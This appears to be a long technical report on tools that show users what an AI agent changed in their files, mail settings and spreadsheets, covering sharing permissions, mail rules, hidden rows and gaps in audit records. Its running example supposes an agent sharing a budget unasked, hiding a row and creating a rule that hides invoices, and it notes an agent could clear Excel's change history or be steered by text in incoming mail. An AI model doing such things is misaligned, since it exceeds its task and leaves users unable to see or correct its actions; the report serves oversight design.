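*Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2006) presents ways to analyze access policies whose surroundings change over time. A change display can do something simpler and date its count of people with access, for example "At 15:40 on 7 October, 61 people could open this folder. Anyone who joins Q3 partners later will also be able to." The second sentence matters more in the long run, because the manager learns from it that whoever runs the group can now decide who reads her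 budget.

Changes in group membership also make it harder to tell what the agent did. Suppose "Q3 partners" had been on the folder's list all along, and two people joined the group during the task. The number of people with access would rise from 61 to 63, and the program might wrongly attribute the rise to the agent. To avoid this, the program can apply both the old and new permission lists to the later membership. It then gets 63 both times, which shows that the permissions did not cause the rise. But an agent that can edit the group could have added the two people itself, so the program also has to check the action log for membership changes.

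### What Drive and Microsoft 365 report

Google's Drive Activity API reports a sharing change as two lists, one of added permissions and one of removed permissions. Each entry gives the role, who has it (a person, group, domain or "anyone"), and whether others can discover the item without a link. Entries have no field for an expiry date, so a program needs a snapshot of the earlier permissions to report a changed date. Like the rest of the feed, the lists include only what the signed-in user may see.

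Google warns that Drive doesn't support simultaneous permission changes to the same file and applies only the last one. If a colleague changes the sharing at the same moment as the agent, the agent's action log may contain a change that never took effect. The program should read the permissions again after the task and treat that reading as the final state.

Microsoft Graph's delta feed returns changed files and folders, but it was not built mainly to explain sharing. According to Microsoft's *driveItem*, the feed shows the latest state of each item rather than each change. By default it includes sharing information for every changed item, even one that only inherits its permissions, so programs often request permission details for all those items to find the few whose sharing changed.

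A program can narrow this down by adding headers, which are extra instructions sent with a request. The `hierarchicalsharing` header limits the sharing information to the top of each permission hierarchy and to items whose own sharing changed. With the `deltashowsharingchanges` header, Microsoft marks each item that is in the feed because of a permission change, but this header works only with two others. Microsoft doesn't offer these marks for consumer OneDrive accounts, so a display for those users can't rely on them.

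Microsoft's *Best practices for discovering files and detecting changes at scale* describes notifications that a program can receive when an item's permissions change, again only for SharePoint and business OneDrive accounts. The program then queries the feed to find out what changed. These notifications suit continuous monitoring better than a single short task, after which the program can just read the permissions again.

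### A reporting tool with more access than the agent

A program can read the delta feed with the limited Files.Read permission, but Microsoft states that it needs Sites.FullControl.All to process permissions correctly. *How to retrieve complete set of permission changes while utilizing DeltaLinks*, a post on Microsoft's SharePoint blog (SPDev_Support, 2020), explains why. The feed is designed to keep one user's files in sync, so it is meant to return only changes that matter to the account reading it. If a permission change doesn't affect that account's own access, the feed may omit the item.

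In the budget case, the agent gives 57 other people access and the manager's own access stays the same, so a display that reads the feed through her account could miss the change. SPDev_Support describes only one way to get the complete set, which is for the tool to sign in as an application, not on behalf of a user, with Sites.FullControl.All and the right headers. A tool meant to check an agent that handles one person's files would then have full control over SharePoint sites across the organization. Someone who stole its credentials could do more harm than the agent could.

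For a single task, the program usually doesn't need the feed. The agent's working folder is known in advance, so the program can read that folder's permission list directly before and after the task, using the manager's account if that account has access to the list. It should do the same for every other item in the action log. This method misses sharing changes to items in neither the folder nor the log, and the coverage note should include that limitation.

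An organization that needs to monitor everything can have its administrators run a separate service with the broader permission. That service should show each user only the results for their own files, and the agent should have no way to use the service's credentials.

Nangare (2024), in *Delta api does not return "@microsoft.graph.sharedChanged": true for SharePoint drives*, reported on Microsoft's question-and-answer site that the mark was missing in most cases, even though the request included all four special headers. Nangare was signed in on behalf of a user, which may explain the problem, given what SPDev_Support had written about such accounts.

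Another post on the site, *Inconsistency with '@microsoft.graph.sharedChanged' Property During OneDrive Delta Queries*, gives steps to reproduce a narrower fault. The developer shared a file through a link with an expiry date, and the feed returned the file with the mark. When the developer then changed only the expiry date, the feed returned the file without the mark.

These reports come from individual users, and Microsoft has not confirmed the faults. A program can guard against such faults by reading the permissions of every item the feed returns, marked or not. The second developer concluded that this was necessary, but it loses most of the saving the marks were supposed to provide.

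### Which agent tools can change sharing

Agents usually reach files through a connector, which is software that gives them tools for a particular service. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI applications to other programs. Microsoft's *Work IQ OneDrive reference (preview)* lists a tool that gives people read or write access to a file or folder. The tool normally emails them an invitation, but the agent can turn that off, so it may have shared something even if no email was sent.

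Microsoft's *Work IQ SharePoint reference (preview)* describes a similar tool for sharing files and folders and another for sharing SharePoint lists. It also describes one that moves files between document libraries, which may change who can open them. Neither connector lists a tool for reading an item's permissions or withdrawing access. An agent that has only these tools can share the budget with the wrong person but can't then check who has access or undo the mistake. A display therefore needs its own way to read the permissions.

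A developer can't always tell from a tool's name whether it can change sharing. Microsoft's *Work IQ MCP tool reference (preview)* describes a connector with ten general tools, such as `create_entity` and `do_action`, which act on whatever Microsoft Graph address the agent supplies. The default settings allow addresses under the user's own account, including the user's OneDrive, though each organization can change the list of allowed addresses. An action log that keeps only tool names would show `do_action` whether the agent had sent an email or taken some other action, so the log has to keep the full address and content of each call.

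Google's *New* (2026), which announced a developer preview in May 2026, lists "permissions management" among the abilities of its Drive connector. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* documents a tool that lists a file's permissions but would not by itself let an agent change them. Before deciding what to monitor, developers should check the current tools, using the request in Google's *MCP Reference* that returns the full list.

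Other companies document connectors that can change access in Drive. Arcade's *Google Drive* lists sharing with specific people, revoking permissions, removing collaborators in bulk and controlling access by link. Workato's *Google Drive MCP server* can share with people or groups and update or remove their access. An agent with either connector could make the change in the budget case using a supported function.

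*Task Success Is Not Enough* covered email, calendars and tickets, so its 12.8% figure doesn't measure how often agents share files without being asked. An operator can get a better estimate by logging each sharing call an agent makes and checking whether the user's request called for it.

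## New mail rules, forwarding and delegates

In the budget case, the agent creates a mail rule that marks every incoming message containing the word "invoice" as read and files it in a folder. Over the following weeks, some messages will be missing from the finance manager's inbox, and she won't know that anyone sent them.

### Five settings that redirect or hide mail

A program that monitors only mail rules would miss four other settings: automatic forwarding, delegate access, automatic replies and rules created by an organization's administrators. Delegates can read mail in the original mailbox. An *automatic reply* answers incoming mail with a fixed text, such as a notice of absence. Administrators' rules apply to many mailboxes at once.

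| Setting | In Gmail | In Outlook and Exchange | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail rule | A filter in the account's settings. The user can list filters, as can an app with permission | An inbox rule in the mailbox. The user can list most rules, and an administrator can list more | Usually nothing, but Gmail shows a temporary banner if a filter forwards mail |
| Automatic forwarding | An account setting that the user, or an app with permission, can read | A property of the mailbox that administrators can read | Gmail shows a temporary banner |
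| Delegate | An account setting. The user can read it, but among programs only specially authorized service accounts can | Permissions on the mailbox or its folders. Administrators can list them all | Gmail normally emails the delegate, who has to accept |
| Automatic reply | The vacation responder, an account setting | A mailbox setting | A banner while the reply is on |
| Administrator's rule | A setting in the organization's admin console | A mail flow rule, stored outside the mailbox | Nothing |

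Gmail's temporary banner is the closest thing in the table to a built-in change display. For about a week after someone turns on forwarding, or creates a filter that forwards, Gmail shows the destination address above the inbox with a link to the settings. The banner then disappears, but the forwarding continues. A manager on two weeks' leave may never see it, and someone who reads Gmail in another mail program won't see it either. It wouldn't appear for the "invoice" rule, because that rule forwards nothing. Google can change the banner at any time, so a developer should check how it behaves in a test account and report forwarding separately regardless.

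Outlook doesn't show some inbox rules, but Exchange administrators can list them by adding the `IncludeHidden` switch to the `Get-InboxRule` command. Exchange itself uses a hidden rule to handle junk mail, so a hidden rule isn't necessarily a sign of trouble. A display should report one only if it appeared or changed during the agent's task. An ordinary user's program may not be able to list hidden rules, in which case the coverage note should say so.

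An administrator's rule can look like a change made by the agent. If the organization starts diverting messages with large attachments for inspection on the same day as the task, the manager may notice missing mail and blame the agent. Neither she nor a program using her account can list the organization's rules. The agent can't create them either, unless it has an administrator's credentials, so for most users a line in the coverage note is enough.

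Automatic replies are easy to overlook because they don't move incoming mail, but they can change where people send later messages. If the agent sets a reply asking suppliers to send invoices to a colleague, some will, and they may continue long after the manager has turned the reply off. A display should show the full text of the reply, its dates and who will receive it.

### What current assistants can change

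According to Microsoft, users can ask Microsoft 365 Copilot to create, review, update, disable and delete Outlook inbox rules without opening the settings page. One sample request is to move emails with "Invoice" in the subject to an Invoices folder, which is close to the rule in the budget case. itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a copy of a Microsoft notice to customers, dates the rollout of creating and viewing rules to April 2026.

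Creating mail rules through Copilot is convenient, but it makes them harder to oversee. Someone who creates a rule by hand sees the existing rules on the same page and may notice an unfamiliar one, whereas Copilot shows the list only on request. Topedia's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can now create and list Outlook Inbox rules* adds that Copilot's rules apply only to messages received after it creates them, so a user who checks the inbox right away will see no change.

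Copilot can also set, update and turn off automatic replies. It drafts a reply in the style of the user's earlier ones and can take the dates from an email approving their vacation. Microsoft says the user confirms the draft before Copilot sets it. This works well for a reply because the user can read the exact text that other people will receive. Confirming a mail rule would tell the user less, because someone who approves "move emails containing 'invoice'" has not seen which emails the rule would move.

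Claude, Anthropic's assistant, can create filters in Gmail but apparently can't remove them. Anthropic's list of tools for Claude's Gmail connector includes `create_filter` and `list_filters`, but no tool that edits or deletes a filter, adds a delegate or turns on automatic forwarding. The listed `forward` tool forwards a single message. An agent with only these tools can find a bad filter it made but can't undo it, so the display should link to Gmail's filter settings.

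By default, Claude asks for approval before it sends, replies to or forwards a message, except in Auto mode. On Team and Enterprise plans, owners decide whether members can let these actions run without approving each one. Anthropic's description of the default doesn't mention mail filters, so a developer should test whether creating one also triggers an approval request.

Google also allows only service accounts with authority across the organization to make the API calls that turn on forwarding or add a delegate, so an assistant that an ordinary user has connected can't make them. This limit doesn't apply to an agent that operates a browser, which can open the same settings pages as its user.

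### Google's access controls of November 2026

Google announced new controls on AI agents in Workspace, its suite of office services, on 24 November 2026. Agents will have to connect through Google's own MCP servers or its command-line tool, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026), and enforcement is due to begin on 1 February 2027. Conventional applications can keep using the older programming interfaces. An agent using either of the new routes needs the user's confirmation before it does anything sensitive, such as sending an email, changing who can open a file in Drive or editing many items at once.

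Those examples do not include filters, forwarding or delegates. Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026) lists the same three kinds of operation but limits the first to mail sent outside the company. It adds that administrators set the policy on when an agent must ask for approval. Google may well treat a new filter as sensitive, but neither account confirms this.

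The examples also fit mail rules poorly. A check on bulk edits presumably depends on how many items an operation changes, and creating a rule changes no messages. A check on sending mail applies when the agent sends a message, but if the agent creates a filter that forwards invoices, Gmail sends the copies later. An organization that wants users to approve new filters should therefore have the agent create a harmless one and check whether it asks for confirmation.

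Two other parts of the announcement will help someone building a display. External agents must use their own client IDs, so administrators and users can tell them apart from conventional applications. Google also records agents' operations and users' approvals in the audit log, according to Mynavi News. At first only administrators can audit what agents did and revoke their access, but Help Net Security reports that Google plans to let users do both.

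The new rules may also affect how the display reads the mailbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods* notes that the MCP servers reject clients that aren't agents. A display built as a separate, conventional application would therefore keep using the older interface, which can read filters and forwarding settings. A display built into an agent might have only the agent's tools. Its developer should request the current list of tools from the Gmail server, using the call Google documents, and check that it includes a tool for reading each of these settings.

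Details may still change before February. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports a backlash from business customers and developers, who complained that the controls could make agents harder to build.

### How often agents get filters right

*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents carry out office email tasks, including creating filters. The Microsoft researchers wrote 206 scenarios in 16 categories and drew on requests people had made to a prototype Outlook agent when choosing topics. Setting up mail filters was the seventh most frequent request and updating vacation settings the eighth, so changing mail settings is a normal part of an assistant's work.

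The agents had 46 tools for working on an invented mailbox of 65 messages. Four of the tools listed, created, updated and deleted filters, and five dealt with settings such as the vacation responder. None controlled automatic forwarding or delegates. Eight models attempted every scenario once, with these results:

| Model | Filter tasks passed, of 10 | All scenarios passed, of 206 | Tool calls without an observed failure |
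|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 9 | 61 (29.6%) | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 69 (33.5%) | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 47 (22.8%) | 92.4% |
| o3 | 5 | 46 (22.3%) | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 4 | 58 (28.2%) | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 4 | 57 (27.7%) | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 53 (25.7%) | 95.4% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 43 (20.9%) | 92.1% |

The gap between the last two columns matters most for a change display. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 1,170 tool calls and only four failed, yet it passed only a third of the scenarios. A mail service accepts any filter in the correct format, whether or not it catches the mail the user meant. If a display shows "Rule created successfully" with a green tick, the user learns only that the service stored the rule, not whether it is the right one.

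The filter scores are weak evidence about particular models because there were only ten tasks, so each one is worth ten percentage points. Singh and colleagues give 95% Wilson intervals, a standard estimate of sampling uncertainty, for the overall pass rates. Applying the same formula to the filter tasks gives a range of about 49% to 94% for Sonnet 4.5 and 6% to 51% for GPT-5. These ranges don't account for variation between repeated runs. The runs date from May 2026, and companies have since released stronger models.

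GPT-5 failed 71 of the 206 scenarios without making any tool calls, so in some of its eight filter failures it may have created no filter rather than a wrong one. The pass rate counts both kinds of failure equally, but a missing filter is a much smaller problem for the user than one that hides the wrong mail.

A pass also doesn't prove that a filter was right. The paper doesn't print the ten filter tasks, but it describes how the researchers graded all the scenarios. Some automatic checks only confirm that an item exists. Other requirements were graded by a language model, which was given at most the first 100 characters of each tool call's arguments. The tool for creating a filter takes a name, an on/off setting, the criteria and the actions. If the call lists them in that order, the text given to the model could end before the actions, which determine whether the filter files a message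 or deletes it.

The benchmark also couldn't show a filter operating, because its set of messages was fixed and no new mail arrived. To judge a filter by its results, someone has to apply it to actual messages.

### Why a rule needs a different display from an edit

When an agent changes a budget figure from 4,200 to 4,500, the old and new values fully describe the change. When it adds a mail rule, the state diff contains one new record and no changed messages. The record describes what the rule will do, but not how much mail it will affect or whose. A user might approve "messages containing 'invoice' go to the Invoices folder" without considering that the rule would also move a lawyer's letter about a disputed invoice.

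Most rules have no end date, so one that an agent creates in a second may run for years. Deleting a rule doesn't reverse what it has already done. The messages stay in the folder, marked as read, and the manager still has to find the ones she missed. Offering to undo the rule is therefore simple right after the task, but a month later the display would also need to list the messages the rule had affected.

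If a rule files a message but leaves it unread, the mail program normally shows an unread count next to the folder, which the manager may notice. If the rule also marks the message as read, the count doesn't include it.

### Replaying a rule on past mail

A display can estimate a rule's effect by *replaying* it, which means working out what the rule would have done to messages that have already arrived. The program only reads the messages and doesn't move or change any of them. The procedure has five steps:

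1. Read the complete rule from the service, including its conditions, exceptions, actions and position among the other rules. The agent's own description may leave some of these out.
2. Collect the messages that arrived during a fixed period, such as the last 30 days. Include those that the user has since archived, filed or put in the trash, because the rule would have acted on them before the user did.
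3. Test each message against the conditions, treating it as new and unread.
4. Group the matches by sender, and separate senders connected with the user's request from all others.
5. Show the totals, with a way to open the messages in each group.

In the budget case, the display could show the manager the result of the replay: "In the last 30 days, this rule would have marked 46 messages as read and moved them out of your inbox. Eight were not from the supplier." She can then open those eight. She may keep the rule if they are newsletters, but she will want to change it if one is from the company's auditor.

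The replay also shows that she could narrow the rule instead of deleting it. If the rule had applied only to mail from the supplier, it would have caught the same 38 messages and none of the others. The program can test this narrower version on the same mail before offering it.

In Gmail, the program can run most of a filter's criteria as a search, because filters and the search box use much the same terms. For Outlook, it has to apply the conditions itself and match Exchange's behavior, including whether "invoice" also matches "invoices" or "invoiced". Outlook's command for running a rule on existing mail carries out the rule's actions, so using it for a replay would move all 46 messages.

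If the agent edits a rule, the program should replay both versions and list the messages that only one of them catches. It should also show any change in what the rule does with those it catches. If the agent changes the action from filing to deleting, for example, the number of matches stays at 46, but the display should show that the rule now deletes them. If the agent deletes a rule, replaying the old one shows which messages will now reach the inbox.

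Automatic forwarding affects every incoming message, so the program should count all the mail that arrived in the last month. For an automatic reply, it can count the people outside the organization who would have received one. Adding a delegate needs no replay. The delegate may immediately be able to read years of existing mail, so the display should show how much mail they can read and how old it is.

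### The order of rules and the "stop processing" flag

The 46 matches are the messages that meet the rule's condition, but the rule may not act on all of them. Outlook applies rules in order, and a rule can be set to stop Outlook from applying later rules to the same message. Suppose the manager already has a rule with this setting that moves the supplier's mail to a "Supplier" folder. If the agent's rule comes after it, the 38 messages from the supplier never reach the new rule. The new rule then acts only on the eight messages from other people, which it should have left alone.

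A new rule can also keep an old one from running on some messages. If the agent's rule matches messages containing "invoice", comes first, and has the flag set to stop further rules, an older rule that marks mail from the auditor as urgent won't run on those messages. The state diff shows the old rule as unchanged, although it now runs on fewer messages.

To account for this, the program should replay the whole list of rules with and without the new one, and compare what happens to each message:

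```
before(m) = outcome for message m under the existing rules
after(m)  = outcome for message m with the new rule in its place among them
affected  = {m : before(m) ≠ after(m)}
```

The outcome includes the message's folder, its read status, any labels or flags, and any copies sent elsewhere. In the example with the "Supplier" folder, `affected` contains 8 messages, not 46. Gmail has no equivalent order or flag for filters and applies every filter that matches, but the program still has to include existing filters, because if one of them already keeps a message out of the inbox, the new filter isn't what hides it.

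Even a full replay is incomplete if the program can't read every rule, because a hidden rule or an administrator's rule may catch a message first. If the program can't determine the order in which the rules run, it should report that "46 messages match this rule", not that the rule would have moved all of them.

### What past mail can't show

A replay of past messages covers only people who have already written. If the company hires a new supplier next month, the rule will file that supplier's first invoice unseen. The display should therefore state the condition in general terms next to the count, for example "This will apply to anyone who writes to you about an invoice."

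The chosen period can also miss rare messages. Thirty days of mail may contain nothing from an auditor who writes once a year. A longer period would catch more of these messages, but the program would have to read much more private mail. One compromise is to replay 30 days in full and then search the past year only for matches from senders who didn't appear in those 30 days.

A count of zero may mean that the rule is harmless or that the mail it targets hasn't started to arrive, so the program should display "No messages in the last 30 days matched this rule" rather than "This rule has no effect." Any count may also be too low, because the program can't find messages that the user has permanently deleted.

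A second check after a week or a month would cover some of what the replay misses. The program could count the messages the rule had caught and list any new senders among them. Gmail's history feed records label changes on messages, though it has no entry for the filter itself. But the program would need access to the mailbox after the agent's task ends, which some users will reasonably refuse.

### What security teams look for in new rules

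Security teams already monitor new mail rules, and their criteria can help designers choose which rules to show first. Elastic's published alert for Microsoft 365, *M365 Exchange Inbox Forwarding Rule Created*, detects when someone creates or changes an inbox rule, a mailbox's forwarding settings or an administrator's rule so that mail goes to an address outside the user's domain. It covers redirected messages and blind copies as well as ordinary forwarding.

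Security teams also commonly look for rules that delete messages or mark them as read, but Elastic's alert covers neither. So it would not detect the "invoice" rule, which keeps everything inside the mailbox. An organization with this alert still needs a display of the changes its agents make.

Elastic warns that the alert will sometimes flag legitimate rules, such as temporary forwarding during a vacation or forwarding set up by another application. It suggests that security teams consider excluding the accounts of automated systems that create such rules. That would reduce false alarms, but an organization that excluded its AI agent's account would no longer get alerts about forwarding rules the agent creates.

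A change display can afford to be more sensitive than a security alert. A security team may have to review rules from thousands of mailboxes, while one task by an agent will rarely produce more than a few. The display can show all of them and use the security criteria only to set the order, for example:

1. Rules and settings that send mail to an outside address.
2. Rules that delete mail.
3. Rules that take mail out of the inbox and mark it as read.
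4. Rules that take mail out of the inbox but leave it unread.
5. Rules that only add a label or category.

Within each group, the display can sort rules by how many messages they would have caught from senders unconnected with the request, with the highest count first. The "invoice" rule, which would have caught eight such messages, belongs in the third group. A new delegate from outside the organization should rank with the first group because the effect is similar.

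To decide whether an address is outside the organization, the program should compare the full domain after the @ sign with a list of the organization's domains. Many companies have several, and if the display warned the manager about forwarding to her own company's second domain, she would soon stop paying attention to it.

The ranking does not show why the agent created a rule. The agent may have misunderstood the request, or done exactly what the user wanted. It may also have been influenced by text in an incoming message, in which case the rule may reflect what someone other than the user wanted. The rule alone is not enough to reliably distinguish these cases, so the display should describe what the rule does and how much mail it would have caught, without calling it suspicious.

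## Hidden rows, hidden sheets and altered validation in spreadsheets

In the budget case, the agent hides the freight row, row 14, and removes the data validation from cell D9. Comparing snapshots of the workbook reveals both changes. They are harder to explain to the finance manager, because hiding a row sometimes changes a total and an agent's software can drop a validation rule that the agent never touched.

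### How a workbook stores what it doesn't show

An Excel file marks each hidden row, and Microsoft's *Retrieve a list of the hidden rows or columns in a spreadsheet* provides code that lists the marked rows. Excel stores neighboring hidden columns, however, as one entry with a first and last number, so a program that compares hidden columns before and after an agent's edits should first expand each entry into individual columns. Otherwise, if columns D to F are hidden and the agent unhides E, the program would report one deleted entry (D to F) and two added entries (D and F).

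A filter also hides rows that fail a condition, such as "department is Sales". In an Excel file, a filtered row has the same mark as one that someone hid by hand, and Microsoft's code returns both in a single list. To tell them apart, a program also has to read the sheet's filter settings and work out which rows fail the condition. Google Sheets makes this easier by providing one field for rows that a user hid and another for rows that a filter hides.

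A user can hide a whole sheet by right-clicking its tab and bring it back from the Unhide menu. Excel also has a "very hidden" state, which Microsoft's *Hide sheets and use the xlVeryHidden constant in a macro* describes as a way to keep a sheet off the Unhide list. According to Microsoft's *Retrieve a list of the hidden worksheets in a spreadsheet document*, people put a sheet in this state by writing code. Few office workers would do that by accident, but an agent that edits workbooks by writing code can do it in one line. A display that reports a very hidden sheet should offer to make it visible, because the user won't find it in the Unhide menu.

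Some stored settings can change a workbook's results without hiding anything. A *named range* is a label for a group of cells, so a formula can use `SUM(Costs)` instead of listing them. If the agent redefines "Costs" to leave out the last row, the total falls but the formula stays the same. Links to other workbooks can change in a similar way. Excel stores a linked formula with a number in place of the other file's name, and records separately which file the number refers to. If an agent changes only that record, the formula draws on a different file, but a program that compares the stored formulas will find no difference.

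*Protection* stops people from editing locked cells. Removing it has no immediate effect, but the next person who types a number into a formula cell will overwrite the formula.

| State | In an Excel file | In the Google Sheets API |
|---|---|---|
| Row or column hidden by hand | A `hidden` mark on the row, or on a group of columns | `hiddenByUser` |
| Filtered row | The same `hidden` mark, plus the filter's settings | `hiddenByFilter` |
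| Hidden sheet | The sheet's state is `hidden` | `hidden` in the sheet's properties |
| Very hidden sheet | The sheet's state is `veryHidden` | No equivalent |
| Data validation | A list of rules for each worksheet, with some rules in a separate extension block | `dataValidation` on each cell |
| Named ranges | A list in the workbook's main part | `namedRanges` |
| Protection | A setting on the sheet and a lock on each cell's style | `protectedRanges` |
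| Links to other files | A separate part for each linked workbook | Formulas such as `IMPORTRANGE` |

By default, a request to the Google Sheets API returns no details of individual rows or cells, so a program that doesn't request them could wrongly report that no rows are hidden. Labnol's *How to Get Hidden and Filtered Rows in Google Sheets with Google* gives a script that requests only the two hidden-row fields and the sheet's ID. A display can use this method to check for hidden rows without downloading the spreadsheet's contents.

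The script needs two changes before a display can use it. It puts rows hidden by hand and filtered rows in the same list, although Google reports them separately. It also numbers rows from 0, while Microsoft's code numbers them from 1, so a program that used both sets of row numbers unchanged would report the freight row as row 13 in Google Sheets and row 14 in Excel.

### What hiding a row does to a total

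Suppose the budget's five cost rows, 12 to 16, hold 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500, and the agent hides row 14, which holds the 300 for freight. All five rows add up to 1,500, but the visible ones add up to 1,200. The figure in the total cell depends on the cell's formula.

`SUM` adds every cell in its range, visible or not. `SUBTOTAL` takes a code that determines what it calculates and which rows it counts. According to Microsoft's *SUBTOTAL function*, codes 9 and 109 both add and both leave out rows that a filter has hidden, but code 9 includes rows that someone hid by hand and code 109 doesn't.

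| State of the rows | Visible rows add up to | `SUM` | `SUBTOTAL(9)` | `SUBTOTAL(109)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All visible | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Row 14 hidden by hand | 1,200 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Row 14 filtered out | 1,200 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Row 16 filtered out, then row 14 hidden by hand | 700 | 1,500 | 1,000 according to Microsoft, 700 in one demonstration | 700 |

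If the budget uses `SUM` or `SUBTOTAL(9)`, its total still includes the hidden cost and is 300 more than the sum of the visible rows. A supplier who adds up those rows will find the difference and may suspect a concealed charge. Otherwise, they will accept a total that includes a cost they can't see.

With `SUBTOTAL(109)`, the total drops to 1,200 and matches the visible rows, so adding them up won't reveal the problem. The budget is now 300 too low, and anyone looking for the cause won't find an edited figure or formula. Code 109 is common because Excel uses it when a user adds a total row to a table, according to Better Solutions' *SUBTOTAL Function*.

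The last row of the table combines a filter with manual hiding. In the video tutorial *Subtotal 9 versus 109*, Jelen filtered a list and then hid another row by hand. The `SUBTOTAL(9)` figure changed, although code 9 is supposed to include rows hidden by hand. He thought it was a bug, and Better Solutions describes the same behavior. A display should calculate the totals in Excel itself before and after the task, because predictions based on the documentation will sometimes be wrong.

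The program also needs to make sure the totals are up to date. An Excel file stores each formula with its last result. If the agent hides row 14 by editing the file directly, the stored total can remain at 1,500 until Excel opens the workbook and recalculates.

A summary figure can also stay the same by coincidence. The five costs average 300, and so do the four that remain visible, so `SUBTOTAL(101)`, which averages the visible rows, gives 300 before and after the row is hidden. Hiding a column doesn't affect a subtotal that runs across a row, even with code 109. If the budget had one column per month and the agent hid August, the quarter's total would still include it. A program should look for hidden rows and columns directly and use the totals only to explain their effect.

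For the budget, the display could show "Row 14 (Freight, 300) is now hidden. The total of 1,500 still includes it." If the formula uses code 109, the second sentence should be "This lowered the total from 1,500 to 1,200." The label "Freight" helps the manager recognize the row if its number has changed.

Filtering usually leaves more visible signs than hiding rows by hand. In Excel, a filtered column has a funnel icon in its header and the remaining row numbers turn blue, while a row hidden by hand leaves only a gap in the numbers. A filter is also easier for the manager to undo, since clearing it brings back every row it hid. The display should still report a new filter, particularly if a total depends on it.

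### Two accidents with hidden data

A well-known accident shows how people can overlook hidden data in important files. In September 2008, Barclays was buying much of the US business of Lehman Brothers out of bankruptcy, and its law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, had to prepare a list of the contracts Barclays would take over. The spreadsheet listing them also contained 179 contracts that Barclays did not want, in hidden rows. The firm later told the court that a junior lawyer who didn't know about those rows had reformatted the spreadsheet late at night and converted it to a PDF. The rows reappeared, and the list reached the court with the 179 extra contracts on it. The firm noticed only after the judge had approved the sale.

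In August 2023, the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom-of-information request about how many officers and staff it had at each rank and grade. The spreadsheet it released had the right numbers, but it also contained the surname, initials and rank or grade of all 9,483 officers and staff, in what the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, called a "hidden" tab. The file was on a public website for more than two hours. In 2024 the regulator fined the police service £750,000.

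Accidents like these become public because they cause harm, so we can't use them to estimate how often readers miss hidden cells. Neither involved an AI agent. But the people who prepared these files had good reason to check them and still missed the hidden data, so it is hard to argue that a busy manager will spot one hidden row in a budget.

The first accident happened because hidden rows became visible. An agent can cause the same problem if it copies the values from a workbook into a new one, because the copy doesn't include the setting that hid the rows. A display of the agent's changes should therefore report rows that became visible as well as rows that became hidden.

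The Northern Ireland case is harder to catch with a state diff, because a sheet that was hidden before the agent started work, and that the agent does not change, does not appear in the diff. The manager in the budget case is about to send the workbook to a supplier, so the display should list everything hidden in the file and separate what the agent hid from what was already hidden.

### What Excel's Show Changes pane records

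According to Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook*, each entry in the Show Changes pane lists what changed, who changed it, where and when, along with the cell's previous value. The pane goes back up to 365 days. In Excel for the web, the limit used to be 60 days.

The pane covers changes to values and formulas, including those caused by moving, sorting, inserting or deleting cells. Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel* says that it currently omits:

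- hiding cells and filtering
- formatting
- edits to charts, shapes and other objects
- operations on PivotTables, which are summary tables that Excel builds from other data

The manager would therefore see the agent's new figures in the pane but not the hidden freight row. If the total uses `SUBTOTAL(109)`, the pane probably won't show why it dropped to 1,200 either, because nobody edited the formula. Microsoft doesn't list data validation among the omissions, but it says the list is incomplete. A validation rule is neither a value nor a formula, so a developer should assume that the pane leaves it out unless a test shows otherwise.

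The pane may also omit a cell's previous value if the cell was changed through code or an add-in, according to Microsoft. Many agents make their edits this way. The manager could then see that a figure is now 4,500, but not that it used to be 4,200.

Uploading or replacing the file can empty the pane. If the agent downloads the budget, edits it and uploads the new copy, the manager may find no changes listed and could conclude that nothing was changed. The record of her colleagues' earlier changes will be gone too. Editing the file in an older version of Excel, or using some features that the pane doesn't track, can also empty it.

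Anyone editing in Excel for the web can also clear the pane for everyone from the File > Info menu. Microsoft says this can't be undone, though earlier versions of the workbook remain in Version History. An agent that operates a browser could do this too, so a display should not depend on the pane's record and should keep its snapshots where the agent can't access them.

Asking Copilot, Excel's built-in assistant, doesn't get around these gaps. Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* suggests the question "What changes has Copilot made to this workbook?", but says Copilot reports only what is in the workbook's change history. If Copilot had hidden row 14, that history would not show it. Microsoft's *Get help with unsaved changes in Excel* describes a separate pane that lists edits not yet saved to the cloud, but this pane also omits hiding and filtering.

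Google Sheets keeps an edit history for each cell and a version history for the whole spreadsheet. Cell history can show who changed a figure, but not that a row was hidden, because hiding a row doesn't edit any cell. The manager could open an earlier version and look for a row that has since disappeared, but she would first have to suspect that one was missing, and then compare the two versions by eye.

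A file-comparison tool does that work for her. Microsoft includes one, Spreadsheet Compare, with some business editions of Office. It compares two saved workbooks and lists the differences by category, such as formulas, macros and cell formatting. Because it reads the files themselves, it works whether a person or a program made the edits, even if the agent replaced the whole file.

The tool needs a copy from before the task, which Version History can often provide. It may list many differences, most of them changes to figures that the user requested. Before relying on any such tool, a developer should hide a row and remove a validation rule in a test copy, then check that both changes appear in the results.

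### Features that disappear when a program saves the file

Many agents edit workbooks by writing short Python programs, often with openpyxl, a free library that reads and writes Excel files without Excel. openpyxl reads only the parts of a file it supports, so when the program saves its changes, the library writes a new file without the other parts. openpyxl's *Tutorial* warns that shapes will be lost from an existing file if a program opens it and saves it under the same name.

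Excel's newer features are especially at risk. Excel stores those added since the file format's first version in extension blocks, separate from the standard contents. openpyxl recognizes some of these blocks but doesn't keep them, and it prints a warning when it drops one. Steve B. (2020) asked about one such warning in *UserWarning*, a post on the library's discussion forum: "Conditional Formatting extension is not supported and will be removed".

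| Feature | What happens when openpyxl saves the file | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Lost | The library's tutorial |
| Macros | Lost unless the program asks to keep them | The library's tutorial |
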